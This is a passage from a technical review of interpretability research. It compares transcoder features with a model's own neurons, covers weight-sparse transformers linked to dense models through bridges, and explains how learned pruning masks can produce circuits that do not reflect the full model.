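Neuron features are a small share of the features in most transcoders but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In late layers, they account for more than half of all activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share of the features grows with model size in the Gemma 3 family, but only because larger models have more neurons and the transcoders all have the same width.

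The same pattern appears in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. In the first third, they never exceeded 33%. In a typical graph, therefore, many of the late features match neurons in the original, while most of the early ones do not.

### Do the other features reflect the original?

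A feature that matches no single neuron could still be real, because it might stand for something that the original represents with several neurons together. Shabalin and Piotrowski used three tests to look for signs of this.

If a feature captures part of the layer's computation, it should account for part of the layer's Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so the researchers could calculate each group of features' contribution separately. In Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone also had a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features had a similarity of only about 0.05.

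Neuron features have an advantage in this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. But features that merge a few neurons would also score well. Suppose N neurons are equally active, with input and output directions all at right angles. A copy of one neuron has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with the layer's Jacobian, and so does a feature that averages the directions of two of the neurons. The other features' low score is therefore evidence that few of them are simple combinations of active neurons. It is weaker evidence against features that the original stores in superposition across many neurons, because Olah expects interference to distort the layer's Jacobian in that case.

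Sparsity limits a transcoder's Jacobian, but that limit does not explain the low overall score either. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the layer's most active neurons, using the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder, and they came close to the best score possible with that many units.

Making transcoders larger may not help. Lindsey and colleagues found that the Jacobian match got worse as transcoders grew, in the same 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that neuron features become a smaller part of the total. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders, neuron features fell from 25% to 13% of activations as the number of features rose from 32,000 to a million. Lindsey and colleagues propose sparse mixtures of linear transforms, which replace features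 with units that each apply a small matrix to the input instead of writing a fixed vector. These matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders at the same sparsity.

### Training the same transcoder twice

The second test is whether a feature reappears when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Features that reflect structure in the original network should appear each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that SAE features often fail this test. Only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features also appeared in one trained with another seed.

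Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. At a width of 262,000 features, about 89% of neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with 3% of other features. Quadrupling the width added fewer than 2,000 recurring features.

JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. At the same width, they had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. Most of the 13 open-source transcoders use JumpReLU, so the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the original is too strong for the transcoders people commonly use.

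Recurrence across training runs is also imperfect evidence that a feature matches something in the original. A feature can recur because the training data and the sparsity penalty favour it. Olah's memorising transcoder would probably learn its feature for the repeated input from any random start, even though the original has no such unit. A feature can also describe something real and fail to recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable SAE features rarely reappear individually but lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Two training runs may describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. However, the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

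### How far features move during training

The third test compares each trained feature's encoder with its random starting direction. If the data determine what a feature should detect, training should turn its encoder towards the direction that detects it, wherever the encoder started. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up almost at right angles to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. Random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, which means that many of the other features kept much of their starting direction.

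JumpReLU transcoders were again an exception, because most of their active features moved far from their starting points whether or not they matched neurons. The second and third tests therefore support the same conclusion for TopK transcoders but are inconclusive for JumpReLU ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried initializing the encoders with the neurons' input directions. This raised the proportion of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%, and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Two transcoders can therefore imitate the same layer about equally well with very different encoders, so low error does not show that either has found the original's units. A close match with a neuron is also less informative if the feature's encoder started at that neuron's input direction.

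*Sparse Transformer* also shows, using a network whose units are known, that a transcoder can have low error without closely matching the original units. Its transcoder had the right number of features, the right sparsity and a normalised error of only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest transcoder vector was just 0.709.

### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

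If the neurons contain most of what matters, they should also make a good sparse replacement for the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the strongest neurons at each token, set the rest to zero and compared the result with transcoders. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the layer's output, and the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

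The pruned neurons did badly on both FVU and KL divergence at first. In Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. The researchers then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this map, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a much higher FVU. This pattern held across several models. Additional trained corrections reduced the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence.

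This split is possible because later layers use some parts of a layer's output more than others. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A substitute that reproduces only the first number has an FVU of about 0.01 but loses everything the later layers use. One that reproduces only the second has an FVU of about 0.99 but leaves the predictions unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

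The comparison does not show that the original's neurons outperform transcoders without correction, because the correction changes the vector each neuron writes, though not the inputs that activate it within the layer. In Gemma 3 4B, each correction map has about 6.6 million weights. The maps were also trained directly to match the original's predictions, and the paper describes no equivalent step for the transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found with GPT-2 that transcoders can benefit from such training too. The Jacobian comparison is better evidence for the neurons because it used them without any correction.

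### Removing the features for addition

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B offers a more direct test, because researchers had already found the neurons responsible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single MLP layer.

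Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. In an open-source transcoder with 131,000 features they found 87, of which 63 had decoders closely aligned with one of the neurons. The table shows how accurately the model added when they removed the contributions of different groups from the layer's output:

| What they removed | Accuracy |
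|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 aligned features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The features clearly capture much of what the 28 neurons contribute. The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to the neuron features, but its appendix shows that this required removing all 87 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. If they were only artifacts, removing them along with the 63 should have left accuracy near 75%. Perhaps either group can partly make up for the loss of the other, which would mean the 24 features carry information that the model uses.

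### Tracing circuits in the original's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits without a transcoder. Earlier comparisons found that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues point out that these comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

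A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. For a pair of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", the method multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the choice between "are" and "is". To estimate this effect, Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's gate at their values for the sentence. This simplifies the model without training any new parts, and the researchers use the simplified model only to choose the circuit. They test the circuit in the original model by setting all the other neurons to their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 200 of the model's about 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly.

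Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups much like those in Haiku's attribution graph, including neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron for naming a capital could usually make the model answer with the state instead.

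This makes it less likely that the two-step account is a product of transcoders, because the researchers changed only units that exist in the original. It does not confirm the graph for Haiku, which is a different model.

Neuron circuits remove the need to show that a trained substitute matches the original, but researchers must still show that the circuit describes the model correctly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they restricted the connections between neurons as well, they needed about 100,000 connections to retain 80% of the behaviour. Selecting 23 of 257 neurons by hand makes the account readable but leaves out most of the circuit.

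### Concepts that single neurons do not isolate

Researchers disagree about how much readability one loses by working with neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports using them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons did at least as well as transcoder features on average across 113 tests of detecting concepts such as sentiment or toxicity. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse features to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model, and these features scored higher than neurons on automated interpretability tests.

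Transcoder features outperform neurons most clearly on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated each one most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the chosen features and almost none of the chosen neurons. Neurons can still help detect the pairs, but almost no neuron is devoted to a single pair. But the advantage of transcoders depends heavily on how they are trained. One transcoder for Qwen 3 4B succeeded on 21.7% of the pairs, while another, trained with a simpler objective, succeeded on only 2.6%.

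A transcoder can also separate a neuron's meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer matter. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to various colours, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder for this layer had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". One feature's output vector was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' vectors (cosine similarity 0.85). The original might represent "red" by such a combination, but Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as preliminary evidence and are unsure how far the original represents such features.

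*Sparse Transformer* shows how neurons could be the wrong units. It trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one with eight times as many neurons. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of what a typical dense neuron represented. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and two unrelated word patterns. If MLP layers in ordinary language models are compressed in a similar way, features that match single neurons would be faithful to the network's parts but not correspond to separate concepts.

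The Jacobian test cannot settle this because it covers only very small input changes. A JumpReLU feature just below its threshold contributes nothing to the Jacobian, but a slightly larger change would switch it on at a substantial value. The test therefore cannot show whether features switch on under the right conditions. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how closely transcoders match the original under larger interventions, and they studied only strong neuron activations.

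## Weight-sparse transformers linked to a dense model

Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons avoids the doubts about transcoders, but many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose neurons are easier to read because most of the weights are zero. These sparse models contain small, clear circuits, but it is much less certain that the circuits explain an ordinary dense model.

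### Small circuits at a high price

Most of the sparse models have eight layers, and all learn to predict Python code. Training starts with every weight free to take any value. The share of weights that are nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero wherever a layer reads, computes or writes.

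A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer connections per neuron. Wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. However, the researchers found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The researchers measured circuit size using 20 tasks they wrote, in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the right continuation of a variable name is ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they pruned a sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code, looking for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

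This comparison counts connections, meaning nonzero weights between individual neurons and channels (single entries of the vectors that layers read and write). It does not show that the dense model uses a more complicated algorithm, because it could spread the same algorithm over more connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and only about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues therefore aim mainly for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

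### How a sparse model closes a string

To close a Python string, the model has to predict a quote that matches the opening one, for example after `print('hello`. Its circuit does this in two steps.

In the first step, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the token that contains the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type of quote.

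In the second step, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to determine where to attend and the second to determine what to copy. Suppose the neurons have the values 1 and −1 at the opening quote in the example, and 0 at every other token. The last token then attends mainly to the opening quote and copies the −1, which makes a closing single quote more likely.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope researchers could find a circuit this isolated without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit for counting brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that pruning can also misrepresent the sparse model itself.

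### How bridges connect the two models

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained new sparse models together with bridges to it, one before each attention and MLP layer. A bridge's encoder, f, translates the dense model's residual stream, h_d, into the sparse model's, h_s. It is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder, g, is a linear map in the other direction. Training works as follows:

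1. Run both models on the same text and record h_d and h_s at every bridge.
2. Penalise the squared difference between f(h_d) and h_s, and between g(h_s) and h_d, after normalising for size.
3. Start a run in the dense model, translate its activations at one bridge, and finish in the sparse model. Penalise the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.
4. Do the same for hybrids that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one.
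5. Penalise the sparse model's own errors in predicting the next token.

Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose hidden units are the channels of the sparse model's residual stream. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct the dense activations, but here the sparse model must also be able to compute the hidden units at one bridge from those at the previous one.

A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers. Either the dense or the sparse model can supply each of these eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Training covers only the 16 hybrids that switch models once, at one of eight bridges and in either direction.

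The addition networks L and R show why accurate hybrids are not enough on their own to establish that two networks compute the same way. Suppose R is the dense model. On the input (1,2,3), R's first step leaves a = 1 and b+c = 5, while L's leaves a+b = 3 and c = 3. Each network then adds its two numbers. If a bridge passed R's numbers to L unchanged, L would correctly output 1 + 5 = 6. The same would work on every input, so the hybrids would be perfect even though the networks add in different orders.

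The difference shows up in the reconstruction error, because a and b+c do not determine a+b. If the digits are random, the best linear map fails to explain a quarter of the variance in a+b and half of the variance in c. Training also adjusts the sparse model, so it would tend to push L towards R's order.

Bridges therefore constrain the sparse model much more than matching the final output would. The sparse and dense models can still differ within a layer, as with the datapoint feature in Olah's transcoder. Gao and colleagues don't report how accurate their bridges were, so it is unclear how much of the dense model's computation the sparse one reproduces.

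### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel of a sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. They chose each channel by hand, looking for one that mattered for the task and had a clear meaning. They then recorded its activation on the actual prompt, a, and on a prompt that calls for the other answer, a′. At each token, they added this vector to the dense model's activations:

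s · (a′ − a) · d

Here d is the direction the bridge assigns to the channel in the dense model, and s is the strength of the change, from 0 to 1.

The first test used the quote task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse one. The channel recorded the type of quote. The prompt contained a string opened with a double quote, and the researchers shifted the channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

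In the second test, the model had to predict either a colon, which follows "while True", or a new line, which follows "return True". The channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and shifted the channel towards its value for "while True". This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. The researchers describe this as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

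As in the Dallas experiment, the results show how the model's later layers respond to a direction, but not how its earlier layers computed what the direction represents. A researcher might also find such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from those on single-quoted ones.

The bridges' training also makes success more likely. It penalises hybrids that finish in the dense model if they don't reproduce that model's predictions, so the decoder learns to produce activations that make the dense model close a string correctly. Training only translates whole activation vectors, so changing a single channel is still a new test, though not a fully independent one.

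Both changes were also made late in the network, at the input to the final attention layer in one case and the final MLP layer in the other, so they tested only the last steps of the computation. A test of the whole quote circuit would also suppress the channel that detects an opening quote. If the dense model works in the same way, translating that change to it should make its attention heads stop attending to the quote.

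Gao and colleagues still called their results on dense models preliminary when the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. No larger test of bridges between sparse and dense models seems to have followed.

### An attack that also fools dense models

The bracket-counting circuit provides evidence that does not depend on bridges. The task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. In the sparse model, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A second head promotes two closing brackets if that average is above a threshold.

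This average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model would probably misclassify it as flat.

Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model does make this mistake on long nested lists. Its errors closely followed the activation of the channel that stores the average. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability.

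This is useful evidence because someone who studied only the sparse model could have predicted a failure in the dense ones. No bridge connected the models, so training could not have built in the agreement. The researchers conclude only that the weakness is not limited to sparse models, which the result supports.

But a dense model could fail on long lists without averaging over brackets. Suppose an attention head gives the outermost bracket 20 times as much weight as any other token. The bracket receives 20/30, or 67%, of the head's attention when there are ten other tokens, but only 20/80, or 25%, when there are 60, so its signal also weakens as the list grows. Very long nested lists may also be rare in the training data, in which case many different mechanisms could fail on them.

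A more specific test would add closed lists earlier in the code. These should cause errors in a model that averages over all opening brackets, but not in one that tracks which brackets are still open. Researchers could also look inside the dense model for a signal that shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens.

As further evidence that sparse and dense models are alike, Gao and colleagues report that both have high losses on largely the same tokens. The correlation is about as strong as between dense models trained from different random seeds. But this compares only outputs, and some tokens, such as the name of a new variable, are hard for any model to predict.

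### Hybrid runs with transcoder adapters

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (February 2026) uses hybrid runs to study how fine-tuning changes a model. The original model here is a reasoning model, fine-tuned from an earlier base model. The altered model keeps the reasoning model's attention layers but uses the base model's MLP layers. Beside each MLP layer is a small transcoder, called an adapter, which supplies the difference:

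new MLP output = MLP_base(x) + T(x)

For the main pair of models, which have about 7 billion parameters, the researchers trained five sets of adapters of differing sparsity. Without adapters, the altered model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. With the densest adapters, the rate fell to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the MLP layers directly on the same data gave 8.5%, so the adapters came close to the best result one could expect from that data.

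Because the altered model keeps the original's residual stream, it needs no encoders or decoders. Training can pass activations straight from one model to the other and penalise the KL divergence of the resulting hybrid's predictions, a penalty called the bridging loss. This loss and a similar penalty on the altered model's final output together roughly triple the compute needed for training.

When the researchers removed the bridging loss, the error in reconstructing the original model's activations stayed very low, but the KL divergence of the hybrids rose, most of all when adapter layers replaced the original's final layers. Training on hybrids would be expected to improve them, but the experiment also shows that activations can match closely and still differ enough to change how the layers that use them respond and what the model predicts.

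With the bridging loss, replacing only some of the layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them. This suggests that, unlike the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, later adapters were not correcting the errors of earlier ones. The match was still imperfect over long answers. An altered model that averaged 1.4 active features per token fell into repetitive text on 8.3% of benchmark answers, compared with 0.2% for the original.

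The researchers also used the adapters to study why the reasoning model often writes "wait" and reconsiders. They traced this to about 5,600 of the 229,000 adapter features. Removing these features from the altered model reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. To test the original model, they subtracted the same features' outputs from it at half strength. Its answers became shorter and slightly less accurate. Subtracting the outputs at full strength made its text incoherent.

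The test is again weak evidence about what makes the original model hesitate. Most of the features directly promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", so subtracting their outputs would make those words less likely in any case.

### Reading single weights

Bridges between sparse and dense models would matter less if researchers could read a dense model's weights as easily as a sparse one's. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on individual weights. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is a number.

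To check a weight's rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose removing it completely raises the loss by 0.0004. If the rule is "numbers" and keeping the weight only on numbers cuts that increase to 0.00005, the rule accounts for 87.5% of the effect. They then kept the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little of the effect. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the effect and the opposite rule recovered at most 25%. A rule could not apply to more than half of all tokens.

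The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, and the share that passed reliably on ten new samples:

| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Testing the rules on new samples is important because most of the rules for dense weights fit chance patterns in the original text. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules were simple, usually depending on one token or its neighbours, so they could miss weights with more complicated roles.

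Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their results therefore do not show that sparse and dense models work differently, because a dense model could carry out the same step with many weights, none of which has a simple rule of its own. But researchers would still need a map between the two models, such as a bridge, to apply labels for a sparse model's weights to a dense model.

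### Comparing circuits, or starting from the dense weights

Another approach is to extract circuits from both kinds of model and count the parts they share. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They then compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance.

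The two versions seemed much more alike when Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each, but much of this agreement came from the rule for breaking ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms differ either, because separately trained models can do the same job with different heads.

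OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the cost of sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this without training a separate sparse model. They approximate each dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

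W ≈ A · B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, they matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the training data. Their circuits also generally needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The match is also easier to check than a transcoder's. A matrix is a linear map, so its Jacobian is the same for every input, and W − A · B determines the error on all of them. This rules out datapoint features that are correct on one input and wrong nearby. But even an exact match would not show that the units between A and B are the right ones, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.

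Errors add up when many matrices change at once, so Yan and colleagues had to train the nonzero values further when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They trained the altered model to predict text well, not to match GPT-2, so its predictions could improve even as its computation became less like GPT-2's.

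## Pruned networks and circuits that differ from the original

Pruning can give a network behaviour it did not have before, although it looks safer than training a transcoder because every unit and weight in the pruned network also exists in the full model. Researchers usually use an optimiser to select which units to delete, and the deletions it selects can create the new behaviour. When this happens, the resulting circuit explains the pruned network rather than the original model.

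### How a learned mask chooses a circuit

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by training a mask, the set of on-off switches for a model's units. Each switch is a number between −1 and 1. A unit is on when its number is above zero, and otherwise outputs its average activation. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token, and training adjusts it to minimise

task loss + k × number of units left on

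The constant k sets how much an extra unit must reduce the loss to be worth keeping. Switching a unit on or off is a jump with no usable gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. After training, Gao and colleagues keep just enough units to reach the target loss. They also fit a scale and an offset to the circuit's final outputs, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. They run the search 256 times for each model and task to find good settings.

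Training a mask to select units produces much smaller circuits than keeping the units with the largest estimated effects. However, there are a great many possible masks, since a network of 10,000 units contains more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30. The loss falls when the circuit gives right answers on the task, whether or not the full model reaches them in the same way.

Deleting a unit can even create a behaviour. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the score of some word, and a second unit subtracts 2 whenever the first is active. The two effects cancel, so the full model never favours the word. If predicting the word reduces the task loss, the search will keep the first unit and delete the second.

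Gao and colleagues accept that their test is weaker than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs, and that their circuits do not fully pass that stricter test. They argue that freezing units at their averages may push a network into unusual states, but that this should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for random deletions, but an optimiser that compares many possible deletions can find the rare ones where it helps.

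### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori looked for such exceptions. He trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer language models on simple stories, then pruned them on three tasks. On two of the tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. He set deleted units to zero rather than to their average value because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

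In the pronoun task, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, while the ordinary task needed about 10 units for a similar loss. Drori cites earlier studies that found masks that performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

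The nonsense circuit clearly does not explain the full model, since there is no reason to expect the full model to complete sentences this way. But on an ordinary task, the full model and the circuit both give the right answer, so comparing their answers would not show whether pruning had created a mechanism that the full model does not use. The difference in size between ordinary and nonsense circuits is some evidence that the ordinary ones were not created this way. Researchers could prune for a nonsense version of each task and trust the ordinary circuit more if it is much smaller than the nonsense one.

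### Missing steps and changed roles

The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task attends to every token equally and contains none of the units that direct the full model's attention to the name. It keeps only units that respond almost exclusively to names, a shortcut that Drori notes was not available to the full model.

Some units also behave differently once the others are gone. Drori gives three examples:

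- One unit is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model.
- Another is positive at the end of the sentence if the first name is female and negative if it is male, and it lowers the score for "him". In the full model, its activation there does not depend on the first name.
- A third distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

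The first change may be harmless. If the unit is near zero on names of the other gender in both models, its activations on names differ only by a constant, and it separates the genders equally well. The other two changes are more serious, because the full model's activations lack the information the circuit uses. A researcher who labelled these units from the pruned model would mislabel them in the full one.

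### Two rules that fit the same prompts

A circuit can also follow a different rule from the full model's. In another of Drori's tasks, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. All the prompts he used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name:

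| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones. It can't be relying on the second name, since that rule gives the wrong answer on every same-gender prompt.

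Drori pruned this model 100 times, each time with a different random starting mask and data order, and kept the 77 runs with a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had followed the wrong rule. Others did much better, although the runs used the same settings. A researcher who pruned the model only once could have found either kind.

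Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would prevent this mistake. But researchers would have to think of the alternative rule first, which is harder when they don't know how a network could solve the task.

### How LayerNorm amplifies what remains

LayerNorm makes it easier for a few units to replace many, because it rescales each vector to a standard size. Deleting some of the units that contribute to a vector therefore makes LayerNorm amplify the rest.

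Suppose LayerNorm divides the final vector by its length. In the full model, four units each write 1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 3. The vector's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the signal after LayerNorm is 4/5 = 0.8. If pruning keeps one of the four units and reduces the rest of the vector to length 0.5, the vector's length is about 1.12 and the signal is 1/1.12 = 0.89, which is stronger than the signal from all four units in the full model.

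Freezing the scale prevents this. Drori ran the full model on the same text, saved the number each LayerNorm divided by, and used these numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the single unit's signal would be 1/5 = 0.2, so pruning would have to keep more of the four units. With the scale frozen, his circuits became much larger for a given loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In one model, they did better on same-gender prompts than before, but in a smaller model they did worse. Drori found this surprising and suggested that the settings he chose for each model may have been lucky or unlucky.

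The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's outputs might have a similar effect to LayerNorm. If the outputs favour the right answer only slightly, scaling them up makes the circuit look confident. Freezing LayerNorm would not prevent that.

### Deletions that a circuit cannot rely on

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. He thinks setting deleted units to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 units. Some of Gao and colleagues' evidence does not depend on pruning, since their full sparse model made the mistakes on long lists that the bracket-counting circuit predicted.

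Drori tried to measure how much each circuit left out. He ranked the full model's units by how much deleting each one raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing units were active on most text and hard to interpret, and he suspects they only keep activations in their normal range. He therefore doubts this is the right measure.

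A reader of Drori's post proposed a test that prevents a circuit from relying on particular deletions:

1. Choose which units to keep.
2. Let an adversary decide which of the other units to delete and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible.
3. Accept the circuit only if it can still do the task.

The adversary is another mask, trained to raise the loss. It must make the same deletions for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break a correct circuit by exploiting noise on individual inputs. A milder version chooses the deletions at random.

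In the earlier example of two units that cancel each other, the adversary would leave the second one running, and the circuit would fail. The reader adds that this test does not require freezing LayerNorm. A circuit that works only when LayerNorm amplifies it would fail once the adversary left enough other units running.

The test might not catch every omission. If the adversary restored the units that control attention in the pronoun circuit, the head would attend to the name again and the answer would probably still be correct. Passing the test would show that the circuit does not depend on the deletions, but not that it includes every step the full model takes.

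### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Learned masks can also find very different circuits in the same pre-trained model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) pruned the connections between attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 to find a circuit for the indirect object task, in which the model completes sentences such as one about John giving Mary a drink. They then searched for a second circuit, adding a penalty for reusing the first one's connections.

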